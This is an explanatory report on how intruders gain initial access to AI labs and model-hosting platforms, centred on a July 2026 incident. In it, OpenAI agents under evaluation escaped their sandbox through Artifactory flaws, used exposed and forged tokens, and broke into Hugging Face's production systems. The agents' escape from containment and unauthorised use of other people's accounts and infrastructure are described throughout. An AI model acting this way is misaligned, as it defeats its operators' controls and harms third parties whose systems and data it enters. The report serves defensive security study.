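# How attackers gain initial access to AI developers and model-hosting platforms

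## What initial access means and what an AI platform exposes

Initial access is the first unauthorised entry into a computer system. An intruder may log on with someone else's password, exploit a flaw in a server that faces the internet, or come in through a supplier that the victim trusts. Attackers can use any of these routes against companies that develop AI models and against model-hosting platforms, which store, preview or run models and datasets for their users. Both are also exposed in some less common ways, because their machines routinely open files from strangers and run code that models write.

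Initial Access is one of 15 "tactics", or intruder's goals, in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE defines it in one line: "The adversary is trying to get into your network." The longer definition, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, covers any technique that gains a first foothold, whether or not the foothold lasts. A valid account can let an intruder come back for months, but a stolen password stops working once its owner changes it.

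Reconnaissance comes before entry. Someone who lists a company's public servers and reads its engineers' posts has gathered information but has not entered any system. CISA's *Credential Access (TA0006)*, a US government copy of the definitions, includes planning the entry among the uses for such information. After entry, an intruder may gain higher permissions (privilege escalation), move from one compromised system to others inside the same organisation (lateral movement), and steal data (exfiltration). Intrusions do not always pass through every stage. For example, an intruder who arrives with an administrator's password has little need to escalate.

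### The July 2026 intrusion in outline

In July 2026, AI agents (models equipped to act on computers over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, in one of the most closely documented intrusions into an AI platform. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, for the most part, on a research model the company never meant to release. From 8 July they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion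 the next day and went public on 21 July. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI's report, as Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR counted roughly 700 agents that had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents had run code on 41 of the platform's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator control over one cluster of machines. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. CyberScoop reported that in August fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for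 more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

### Access to which system?

According to Hugging Face, hostile code first ran on a single worker. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Fixing the flaw that let the code run would not have removed the intruder's control of the machines or disabled the stolen credentials, so Hugging Face also rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

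The start of the intrusion is harder to date, because initial access is always access to a particular system. OpenAI's agents had permission to work inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but not to enter the rest of its research infrastructure, so their first unauthorised entry was into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 9 July an agent got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform for AI work. The intrusion reached Hugging Face's production servers two days later. The security teams at the three organisations would therefore each identify a different event as initial access. The summary in Hugging Face's own technical timeline, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July and places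 the first of two stages on other parties' infrastructure.

The same question comes up inside a single organisation, because entering a user's account on a platform is different from entering the platform's own servers. OpenAI (2026) used this distinction in a 28 July update to its first public statement. It disclosed that its models had got into four accounts on four other services, and said it had seen no evidence of wider effects on those providers. For the account's owner this is an intrusion like any other, but the provider's servers may record only a customer logging on. An investigator who writes that intruders "got in" with a password or through a flaw therefore also has to say what they got into. The two companies' first statements about what happened in July differed partly because this detail was missing.

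### What there is to enter

A trust boundary is a line between systems or parties where something should check permission. An AI platform has many trust boundaries, and the parts described here differ mainly in who may legitimately reach those boundaries.

The part of a model-hosting platform most exposed to strangers is its repositories, the folders where users publish models and datasets. Anyone with an account can create one. The platform exists to accept files from strangers, so uploading one is not itself an intrusion. The risk depends on what happens to the file afterwards, on the platform's machines or on those of the people who download it. Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that users write and the platform runs.

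Dataset workers are servers that automatically open uploaded datasets to preview or convert them. They let visitors to a dataset's page see the first few rows without downloading the file. Hugging Face described this data-processing pipeline as the place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed", and the July intrusion reached its production servers through a hostile dataset. "Uniquely" may be a little strong, since mail providers and photo-sharing sites also open strangers' files. Datasets are harder to handle safely, though, because some formats let a file refer to other files or include code for loading itself. The platform therefore has to decide which references a worker may follow and what code it may run.

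Inference servers load a trained model and use it to answer requests. They must accept input from customers, and they hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. For a developer that keeps its models closed, the weights are among the most valuable things an attacker could steal.

Other parts of the platform serve the company's internal systems. AI research depends on many ready-made software packages, which programmers publish in public registries. A package proxy downloads these packages, stores copies and distributes them within the company. OpenAI ran one so that the machines in its research environment would not have to contact the registries directly. Such a proxy connects to both the internet and some of the company's most closely guarded machines, so an error in its permission checks can affect both.

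Training and evaluation clusters are the groups of machines used to train and test models. OpenAI's research environment, for example, gave each run its own container, an isolated workspace with a command line, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the container's network access separately. Clusters hold weights, training data and test answers. Most corporate networks are designed on the assumption that the programs running inside them belong to someone the company trusts. That assumption does not hold for these clusters, because an evaluation of hacking skill runs a program that has been instructed to break things.

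Attackers can also get in through staff and contractors. Staff have accounts for email, chat, source code and cloud services, and an intruder may need only a phone call to take one over. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business, describes a criminal group that contacted help desks, impersonated employees and asked for password resets. Contractors also have accounts, often on the same systems as permanent staff, and some are not who they claim to be. Most of the malicious insiders in Mandiant's 2025 cases were North Korean IT workers. Mandiant also found criminal groups bribing employees and contractors for their credentials.

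### Tokens, files, code and unknown flaws

Programs usually log in with a token, a string that stands in for a password and carries set permissions. A read token for a private repository lets its holder download the contents, and a write token lets the holder change or add to them. The server usually checks only the string, so anyone with a copy has the same permissions. An exposed credential is a working password, key or token that anyone can find in a public place, such as in a file its owner uploaded by mistake. An attacker can use one without exploiting a software flaw.

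When an intruder does rely on a flaw, the danger depends largely on what the flaw allows. File disclosure means making a computer return files that it should keep private. Code execution means making it run instructions of the intruder's choice. This is usually more serious, because the intruder can then do whatever the compromised program has permission to do. But servers often keep tokens and keys in their files and settings, so a flaw that only discloses files may still give the intruder credentials for entering another system. According to OpenAI's report, on 11 July a Hugging Face worker first returned files containing production credentials, without running any command, and only later executed the agents' code.

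A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. A known flaw has been published, and it works only against systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix. A zero-day can later become a known flaw. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform for business software, as a zero-day in early 2025, and that six more used it after SAP issued a patch that April. The label "zero-day" refers only to timing, and while some zero-days take great skill to find, others are simple mistakes that nobody had looked for.

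### How often intruders use each route

Security professionals most often quote figures from two annual reports, M-Trends and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Neither gives separate figures for AI companies. The table compares their shares. A dash means that Verizon's summary gives no share for that category as an entry route.

| Route of entry | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
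| Exploited software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Voice phishing (Mandiant) or pretexting (Verizon) | 11% | 6% |
| Foothold left by an earlier intruder | 10% | – |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Compromised website or advertisement | 8% | – |
| Email phishing (Mandiant) or phishing (Verizon) | 6% | 16% |
| Insider | 6% | – |
| Third party | 5% | – |
| Other | 13% | – |

Phishing tricks a person into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Pretexting does this through an invented story and a relationship built on it, often by phone.

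The reports agree that attackers got in through software flaws in just under a third of cases. Mandiant found exploits to be the most common entry route for the sixth year running, whereas Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that this was the first time in 19 editions that anything had overtaken stolen credentials in Verizon's ranking. The samples explain much of this difference. Mandiant counts only its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025 in which it could identify how the attacker got in. Its clients are organisations that called in a specialist firm, which probably tilts the sample towards serious intrusions. Verizon combines cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and cyber-insurers, for a total of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries from about November 2024 to October 2025. It counts a case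 as a breach only if someone obtained data without permission, and its breakdown of entry routes leaves out breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse.

The categories do not match either. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an "exploit" only if the flaw used has a CVE identifier, a number in the public register of software flaws. It puts SQL injection, in which an intruder inserts database commands into a website's input, under "other". Flaws in code a platform writes for its own servers often don't get a CVE identifier. A model-hosting platform runs a lot of such code, so an intrusion through it could fall outside the 32%.

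Verizon's figure for credentials fell to 13% partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately, as Security Point Break (2026) points out. The figure also covers only the first step of a breach. Credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of Verizon's cases, according to Passwork, which sells password-management software and so has an interest in a high figure. Similarly, third parties were the way in for 5% of Mandiant's cases but were involved in some way in 48% of Verizon's.

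Many AI companies run mostly on rented cloud computers, so Mandiant's figures from cloud investigations may be the better guide for them. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing led in those investigations with 23%, followed by third-party compromise at 17% and stolen credentials at 16%. Exploits accounted for only 6%.

All these figures cover a period before attackers made heavy use of AI agents. Kutscher (2026), in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported for CyberScoop that the attackers were pairing automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial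 ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found nothing novel in them, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency also said the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. At a conference that month, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that fits this pattern. The attacker named the target and asked a model to find a way in, with hardly any further instruction, and 90 minutes later the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw.

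The November finding covers what the NCSC had seen up to then, and the agency expects more. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The July intrusion had already differed from the pattern because OpenAI's agents used zero-days in Hugging Face's software, although they began with 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public.

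## Stolen, leaked and publicly exposed credentials

OpenAI's agents found those 14 credentials in a public dataset. Other intruders steal or forge credentials, and what the victim has to fix depends on how the intruder got them.

Attackers use malware and phishing to take credentials from their owners. One type of malware, the infostealer, copies saved passwords and login records from an infected computer and sends them to criminals, who use or sell them. Changing a password is not enough while the infostealer is still running, because it can copy the new one too. Machines used for writing software hold many credentials. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analyzes the data that one campaign of malicious packages collected from 6,943 machines. The data contained 33,185 different secrets (passwords, keys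 and tokens), at least 3,760 of which still worked.

Many other credentials become public by accident. A programmer may write a key into a file to test something and later upload the file to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Even if someone then deletes the key, earlier versions of the file usually stay readable. The leak leads to an intrusion only if a stranger finds the key and uses it, perhaps years later. Investigators often know only part of what happened. For example, OpenAI has reported where its agents found the tokens, but not how the tokens got there.

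Many services digitally sign the tokens they issue, and their servers accept any token with a valid signature. An intruder who has the secret signing key can therefore write new tokens, choosing the user, permissions and expiry date, without needing anyone's credentials. On 12 July agents used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Nothing suggests that this user had leaked anything. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, which covers the platform's storage system, describes tokens that expire and that go only to someone who already holds a token for the repository. A forged token bypasses both conditions. The agents had to break into Hugging Face by another route to reach the signing material, so the forgery gave them initial access to the user's account, not to the company.

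### How a found token becomes access

*+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how the security company Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face tokens in November 2023. The tokens are easy to search for because they all start with the same few characters. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 results, so Lanyado split the search into many narrower ones.

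A string that looks like a token may no longer work, so Lanyado tested each one by sending it to a Hugging Face service that identifies a token's owner. For each working token, the service returned the owner's name and email address, the owner's organisations and the token's permissions. Lanyado could then list every model and dataset the token gave access to.

A token's access depends on its type and on what its owner can access. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, read and write tokens work on every repository their owner can read or change, including private ones in the owner's organisations. A fine-grained token works only on the resources its owner selects. A write token from a student with one hobby project is therefore much less useful to an intruder than one from an engineer at a large laboratory, although the two look alike.

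Lanyado obtained 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of the tokens, 655 had write permissions, 77 of them to organisations' repositories. An intruder could have used them to alter 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. This access would be enough for training-data poisoning (altering training data to change what a model learns). To demonstrate the access, Lanyado created a repository named "test" inside Meta's organisation on the platform.

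Lanyado also found that some tokens Hugging Face had officially withdrawn could still read private models. The platform's downloadable software refused them, but its servers still accepted them for reading, so a small change to the software was enough to bypass the block. Hugging Face fixed this after Lanyado reported it. The study measured the tokens' exposure but not how many strangers had already used them.

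### The tokens that OpenAI's agents found

OpenAI's agents were using exposed Hugging Face tokens two months before the July intrusion. OpenAI dates the first case to 13 May, when an agent that needed a missing file used someone's token to look for it on the platform. On 26 May, agents found six more tokens and used them to write to the platform. Within about an hour of the first recorded write, they had created a private dataset under one user's account and set up small relay programs in Spaces under two accounts. This happened during unrelated research, and OpenAI has no evidence connecting it to the intrusion.

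The credential from 9 July belonged to a user of a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found it in a public archive of a paste site, where people share text publicly. It let them add files to the user's account, and they uploaded the first one 45 minutes after finding the credential. They kept attack files, stolen data and more credentials there until 13 July. Traces of the account later helped connect OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

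An agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens on the morning of 10 July. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then posted the tokens on an improvised message board where agents in other test runs could get them. The tokens let the agents publish under other people's names, and about 19 hours later an agent uploaded the first hostile dataset used in the intrusion. The agents still needed flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers. Since anyone can register on the platform and upload a dataset, the tokens' main benefit was probably that the agents didn't have to open their own accounts.

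On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. This count excludes the Hugging Face tokens and "a few" accounts that models had entered during other evaluations. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the remaining two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reported that two accounts "had read-only access", but OpenAI was describing what the agents did in those accounts, and the credentials may have permitted more.

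OpenAI did not name the four services. Two cases in its August report resemble the first two accounts: the one at Organization 1, and the customer's application on the cloud platform Modal that agents used as a relay. But the application required no login, and Fortune (2026) quotes a description of it as an "unsecured, user-hosted public endpoint". If it is one of the four, agents got into at most three of them with exposed credentials alone. The report's timeline does mention that agents shared a key for the application, which may be why OpenAI grouped it with the others.

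### How many secrets leak

GitGuardian scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, using known token formats and a machine-learning classifier for passwords and keys that have no fixed format. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before and the largest rise it has recorded. But commits grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

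The number of leaked secrets for AI services rose faster, by 81% to 1,275,105. GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year, which may account for part of the rise, although it also recounted earlier years with its newer methods. Some of the leaks follow from official advice. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and said that popular setup guides recommend putting keys directly into these files. Over 2025 as a whole, 3.2% of commits written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. By December, the agent's rate had fallen to about the human level.

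GitGuardian's totals include students and hobbyists, whereas Wiz, a cloud-security company, looked in 2025 at the private companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI businesses. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65% of those with a presence on GitHub had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify. The figure is so high partly because Wiz searched places that ordinary scans do not, including old versions of files, deleted copies of projects and the logs of automated builds. It also searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors. One company had a verified leak despite having no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, while another had 60 public repositories and no leak that Wiz could find.

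Wiz's study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI companies leak more than other companies of their size. Some of the verified secrets may also have been unimportant, since GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets have inherently low impact. But some of the leaks Wiz found were serious. A Hugging Face token in a deleted copy of one company's project gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees' keys for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, exposed the training data of many private models.

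People can also lose a secret that they never published. The owner of a Space can store credentials with Hugging Face for the application to use. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure* (31 May 2024) reported unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and said the company suspected that someone had reached a subset of these secrets. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them, emailed their owners and advised users to replace their other keys. The disclosure did not explain how the intruder got in, but users' own precautions would not have kept the secrets from someone who had broken into the place where Hugging Face stored them.

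### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian retests secrets it found in earlier years to see whether they still work. Of the secrets it confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those that worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. A secret that still works after its first few months will probably keep working for years.

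These figures probably overstate how long the average leak lasts, because they leave out secrets that had already been revoked when GitGuardian first checked. Owners can act quickly. Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware revoked their tokens the same day Lanyado warned them in 2023. But almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies reached no one or got no answer. For a joint study of leaked private keys, GitGuardian and Google sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations and had a response rate below 10%.

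Many teams leave leaked secrets in place because replacing them is hard, according to GitGuardian. The same key may be in build systems, several repositories and settings shared between teams, and revoking it can break everything that depends on it. Some teams only hide the secret from public view. GitGuardian scanned company-run stores of software images that were open to the internet, and about 18% of them were closed to the public within weeks, but several of the credentials it had found there still worked.

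The owner may also be slow to notice that someone else is using the secret. GitGuardian's article about the July intrusion cites IBM's figure that companies take up to 186 days to identify a breach that begins with stolen or compromised credentials, because a valid login looks like normal activity.

### Is it theft to use a public token?

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, mentioned "stolen credentials", but its update a week later referred to "publicly exposed credentials". The two phrases may describe different credentials. The first statement was explaining how the agents came to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and by then they had extracted production credentials from one of its workers. Nobody had published those credentials, so "stolen" is accurate for them.

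The 14 user tokens were exposed rather than stolen, but the agents' use of them was still unauthorised. The tokens were in a public dataset, so reading them required no permission and crossed no trust boundary. However, the account holders had not invited anyone to act in their names, and a careless upload does not give that permission. The agents crossed a trust boundary when they presented the tokens to Hugging Face's servers, because the servers require proof of the owner's permission and the agents had only the strings.

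By this standard, even checking whether a token is valid counts as using it, which is awkward for security researchers. Lanyado put "steal" in quotation marks when describing access to more than 10,000 private models. The technical steps were much the same as an intruder's, but the purpose was different and Lanyado informed the owners afterwards.

If a token was stolen, someone needs to look for the infected computer or the employee who fell for a phishing message. If it was exposed, there may be no such computer or employee, and the owner needs to revoke the token and find out where else it is public.

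### The 20 million OpenAI logins

In February 2025, a seller called "emirking" posted an offer on a criminal forum for what were supposedly the logins to 20 million OpenAI accounts. The security company Malwarebytes thought phishing was unlikely to yield so many, and suggested that if the claim was true, the seller might have broken into the part of OpenAI's website that handles logins. TechRadar's *Hackers offer 20 million OpenAI credentials for sale* reports this initial theory and later developments.

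KELA, a firm that monitors criminal markets, found every credential in the seller's sample in its own collection of more than a billion records taken by infostealers. A list copied from OpenAI's systems would presumably have included many customers whose computers had never been infected and who were therefore missing from KELA's records. The complete match is strong evidence that the sample came from users' computers. Infostealers record the address of the site each password belongs to, which would explain why the records contained the address of OpenAI's login page. OpenAI said it had seen no evidence connecting the offer to a compromise of its systems.

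KELA had only the sample, however, and inferred the origin of the rest from it. It concluded only that "the majority" of the credentials were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI. The figure of 20 million logins is also unproven, since it came from someone trying to sell them. The offer was good evidence that criminals had passwords for some OpenAI accounts, but very weak evidence that anyone had broken into OpenAI. The account holders were at risk either way, because anyone who logs in to a chatbot account can read the conversations stored there.

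### Defences and their limits

Companies can make tokens expire. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, automated build systems have been able to publish models without storing a token since June 2026. The system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a token that soon stops working. Short-lived tokens would make most old leaks useless to attackers. They help less against a fast intruder, and OpenAI's agents took only 45 minutes to start using the credential they found on 9 July. Some expiring tokens also renew themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the token from a browser login refreshes automatically as long as someone keeps using it. Malware on the same computer may therefore be able to keep it valid.

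Narrow permissions limit what a leaked token can do. In its 2024 statement, Hugging Face said it planned to drop the broad read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the broad ones did. Two years later, its documentation still listed both. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* shows that only organisations on a paid plan can refuse broad tokens, and that the default is to accept them. Fine-grained tokens are not always narrow. On 14 July 2026, the day after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended, the company introduced ready-made sets of permissions for these tokens, and Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) lists one called "Full Access". Even a narrow token might not have helped in July, because permission to change a single dataset is enough to upload a hostile file to it.

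Secret scanning looks for credentials in code and files, ideally before they become public. GitHub's push protection blocks an upload that contains a token in a format it recognises. It misses a new company's tokens until someone adds their format, and GitGuardian gives this as the reason it found 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025. Passwords are even harder to detect because they have no fixed format. Many security teams deal first with the secrets that a program can confirm as working. GitGuardian calculates that this approach misses 46% of the critical ones, though it has an interest in that number because it sells a product that ranks secrets differently. The July case also suggests that detection has gaps. Hugging Face said in 2024 that it had expanded its detection of leaked tokens, but in 2026 an agent found 14 working ones in a public dataset on its platform.

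Revoking a token makes every copy of it useless. Hugging Face now lets anyone who finds a token revoke it, and emails the owner. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so an intruder cannot use it to test tokens. GitHub (2026) runs a similar service, which it extended in March to several more kinds of token. Both depend on a well-meaning person finding the token before an intruder does. When an organisation's administrator revokes a member's token on Hugging Face, the token stops working for that organisation's resources but still works everywhere else.

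Revoking a token does not undo what an intruder has already done with it, nor does it stop an intruder from forging new ones. On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the company's own systems, and used it to forge a new administrator token. Revoking every token OpenAI had ever issued would not have prevented this, because the agents could keep making new ones until the company replaced the key.

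## Zero-days, unpatched flaws and services left open

An intruder without a password can look for a mistake in the software, or in the way its owner set it up. People often call any such mistake a zero-day, but the word properly covers only one of four situations:

- An unknown flaw, the true zero-day, is one that the software's maker has not heard of.
- A known flaw already has a fix, which some owners have not installed.
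- An open service works as designed, but its owner has let anyone on the internet use it.
- A disputed flaw is behaviour that outsiders consider dangerous and the maker considers intended, so the maker does not plan a fix.

These weaknesses differ in who could have prevented an intrusion. A system's owner can install an existing update or close an open service, but usually has to wait for the software's maker to fix a zero-day.

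### The unknown flaws in JFrog Artifactory

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in JFrog Artifactory, the software behind OpenAI's package proxy, to reach the internet from their test environment. Companies can rent Artifactory from JFrog as a cloud service or run it themselves, as OpenAI did. JFrog identified itself as the vendor on 27 July in a blog post, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), which calls OpenAI's finding "a genuine zero-day unknown to the world". OpenAI named the product the next day, Fortune reported.

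JFrog's security advisories list 13 Artifactory flaws published on 27 July. Nine affected 7.161, the newest branch, and JFrog fixed these in release 7.161.15. It also issued fixes for the older branches they affected.

Three of the nine are server-side request forgeries, in which a user gets a server to send a request to an address the user could not reach directly. Package proxies are prone to this flaw because they fetch files for other machines, and a proxy that checks addresses badly can be made to fetch things other than packages. Another three are errors in checking identity or permissions, one of which could make an ordinary user a temporary administrator. One flaw exposed settings that might contain secrets. Another is a path traversal flaw, in which Artifactory unpacked archives without properly checking the file paths inside them, so a file could be written outside its intended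 folder. The ninth is unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that someone else supplied. Without strict checks, that data can make the program run code.

Seven of the nine flaws had been in Artifactory for at least a year. JFrog lists them as affecting every release before 7.111.18. According to *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* (Bissett, 2026), JFrog supports each branch for 18 months, and support for 7.111 ended on 23 October 2026, so that branch dates from about April 2025.

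JFrog's list contains 20 Artifactory flaws published between December 2021 and January 2026, and 43 published between 27 July and 28 August 2026. The number probably rose because researchers and their models had started to examine the software much more closely, since the software is unlikely to have become so much worse in a month.

### How many of the flaws did OpenAI find?

Sources differ on whether OpenAI staff reported eight or nine of the flaws fixed in release 7.161.15. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, counted eight CVEs credited to them in the release notes, and the news site BleepingComputer also found eight, according to ToolsLib (2026). An AI-generated OECD summary, *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), gives nine. The release fixed nine flaws in all, so the summary may have credited OpenAI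 with one that somebody else reported.

Eight is the better-supported figure for that release, but two other flaws credited to OpenAI bring the total to at least ten. The first is CVE-2026-42016, which MITRE's public record (2026) credits to Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI. JFrog published this flaw on 27 July too, but had fixed it in a much earlier release, 7.133.11. The second is a flaw from 12 August. Lutra Security's *Integration credential holders may impersonate users in JFrog Access* (2026) reproduces its record, which also credits OpenAI.

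None of these counts is the number of flaws the agents used. MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) names Matthew Bryant of OpenAI as the finder but lists the discovery method as "unknown". JFrog had worked with OpenAI's security staff before July, so some of the credited flaws may be unrelated to the incident.

### From discovery to disclosure

OpenAI says agents first made themselves administrators of its Artifactory server on 26 June, through a flaw in how the software renewed tokens. OpenAI found the compromise after the server failed on 4 July and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. JFrog published an advisory for what appears to be the same flaw, CVE-2026-65616, on 27 July. Other companies running Artifactory had no public warning in the three weeks between OpenAI's report and the advisory.

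JFrog later wrote that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but did not say which event it meant. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had patched the flaw by 6 July. This fits JFrog's statement if the first event was the server's failure, but agents had by then been administrators for more than a week. "Fully patched" can only refer to flaws that someone has found, and from 8 July the agents used a different flaw.

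From 9 July, the agents exploited another previously unknown flaw, CVE-2026-66384, which let them put their own content in Artifactory's cache under a trusted name. JFrog published the flaw on 12 August with a "medium" severity score of 5.3 out of 10. Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used on 27 August. OpenAI had published its report linking the flaw to its agents the day before, so the listing may rest on that report rather than on attacks by criminals. The case also shows why it is risky to use severity scores to decide which flaws to ignore.

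### Attacks on flaws with a fix

Attackers may start exploiting a flaw only after the software's maker has released a fix. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks that Wiz observed between 15 August and 8 September on companies running their own Artifactory servers. The attackers combined two flaws, the first of which, CVE-2026-42018, let anyone obtain a token for an internal anonymous user. CVE-2026-42016 then let them exchange it for an administrator's token, because Artifactory checked who had issued the first token but not what it permitted. Some intruders created a new administrator account less than five minutes after their first request.

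JFrog had fixed both flaws before the attacks began. A separate flaw, CVE-2026-82329, was more dangerous because it was enough on its own to give an outsider administrator access in the software's default configuration. JFrog published it on 28 August and, as Bissett notes, released fixes for all six supported branches the same day. Attackers were using it by 1 September. The table lists these cases alongside the two flaws that OpenAI's agents used before JFrog had published them.

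| Artifactory flaw | Published | First reported use | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65616 | 27 July | 26 June, by OpenAI's agents | 31 days before publication |
| CVE-2026-66384 | 12 August | 9 July, by OpenAI's agents | 34 days before publication |
| CVE-2026-42016 with CVE-2026-42018 | 27 July and 12 August | 15 August | 3 days after the second publication |
| CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days after publication |

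Three or four days gives a company very little time to test an update before installing it. But these figures cover one product, so they are not an average for 2026. They are also based on when someone noticed the attacks, which may have started earlier.

The three-day figure also makes the owners' position look worse than it was. JFrog fixed CVE-2026-42018 on its 7.146 branch on 28 April, but did not fix it on 7.133 until 12 August. The attack needed both flaws, however, so servers on the 7.133 branch were safe from it if they ran release 7.133.11 or later, which was not vulnerable to CVE-2026-42016. JFrog had reached 7.133.27 by 27 July, so any victims on that branch had missed a long series of updates. Owners on older branches had less warning, because JFrog's published range for CVE-2026-42016 covers everything before 7.133.11.

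The staggered dates also make it unclear whether an attack on CVE-2026-42018 would count as a zero-day attack. Between April and August, JFrog knew about the flaw and had a fix, but not for every customer. If someone had attacked a 7.133 server in June, JFrog would already have known about the flaw, but the server's owner would have had no advisory and no fixed release on that branch.

Once a working attack is public, many people try it. The content delivery network Fastly saw one appear for CVE-2026-82329 on 1 September and counted about 406,000 attempts the next day, according to The Hacker News. Fastly did not say how many succeeded. CISA gave US federal agencies until 5 September to act. JFrog offered a settings change for owners who could not upgrade quickly. Its advisory does not list branches 7.104 and older, which it no longer supports, among either the affected or the fixed versions,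 so their owners cannot tell from it whether they are safe.

Even a quickly installed update may come too late. On several servers that Wiz examined, the attackers had taken the secret that Artifactory machines use to authenticate one another, so the owners had to replace the secret as well as install the fix.

AI companies have the same difficulty with known flaws. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment took control of a machine by finding and adapting an existing attack on a publicly known Linux flaw. OpenAI called the flaw "recent" but did not say how long a fix had been available.

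### Services left open

In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz contacted the company. No security update would have protected the database, because its settings allowed the access.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a Modal customer's application that was open in much the same way. Modal rents out sandboxes, isolated containers in which customers run their own programs. The customer was using them for CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks for testing AI models, and had put the application on the public internet. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that this "allowed anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during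 model testing*.

Axios described Modal as the second company the agents had hacked, but Bubna said that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way". They disagree about which trust boundary the agents crossed. A cloud platform has to isolate its customers from one another and from the systems that run the service. Modal and OpenAI both say the agents stayed inside one customer's container, where that customer had decided who could run code. Both companies had reasons to prefer a narrow account of the damage, but their account fits Hugging Face's description, quoted by Willison, of a "public code-evaluation external sandbox".

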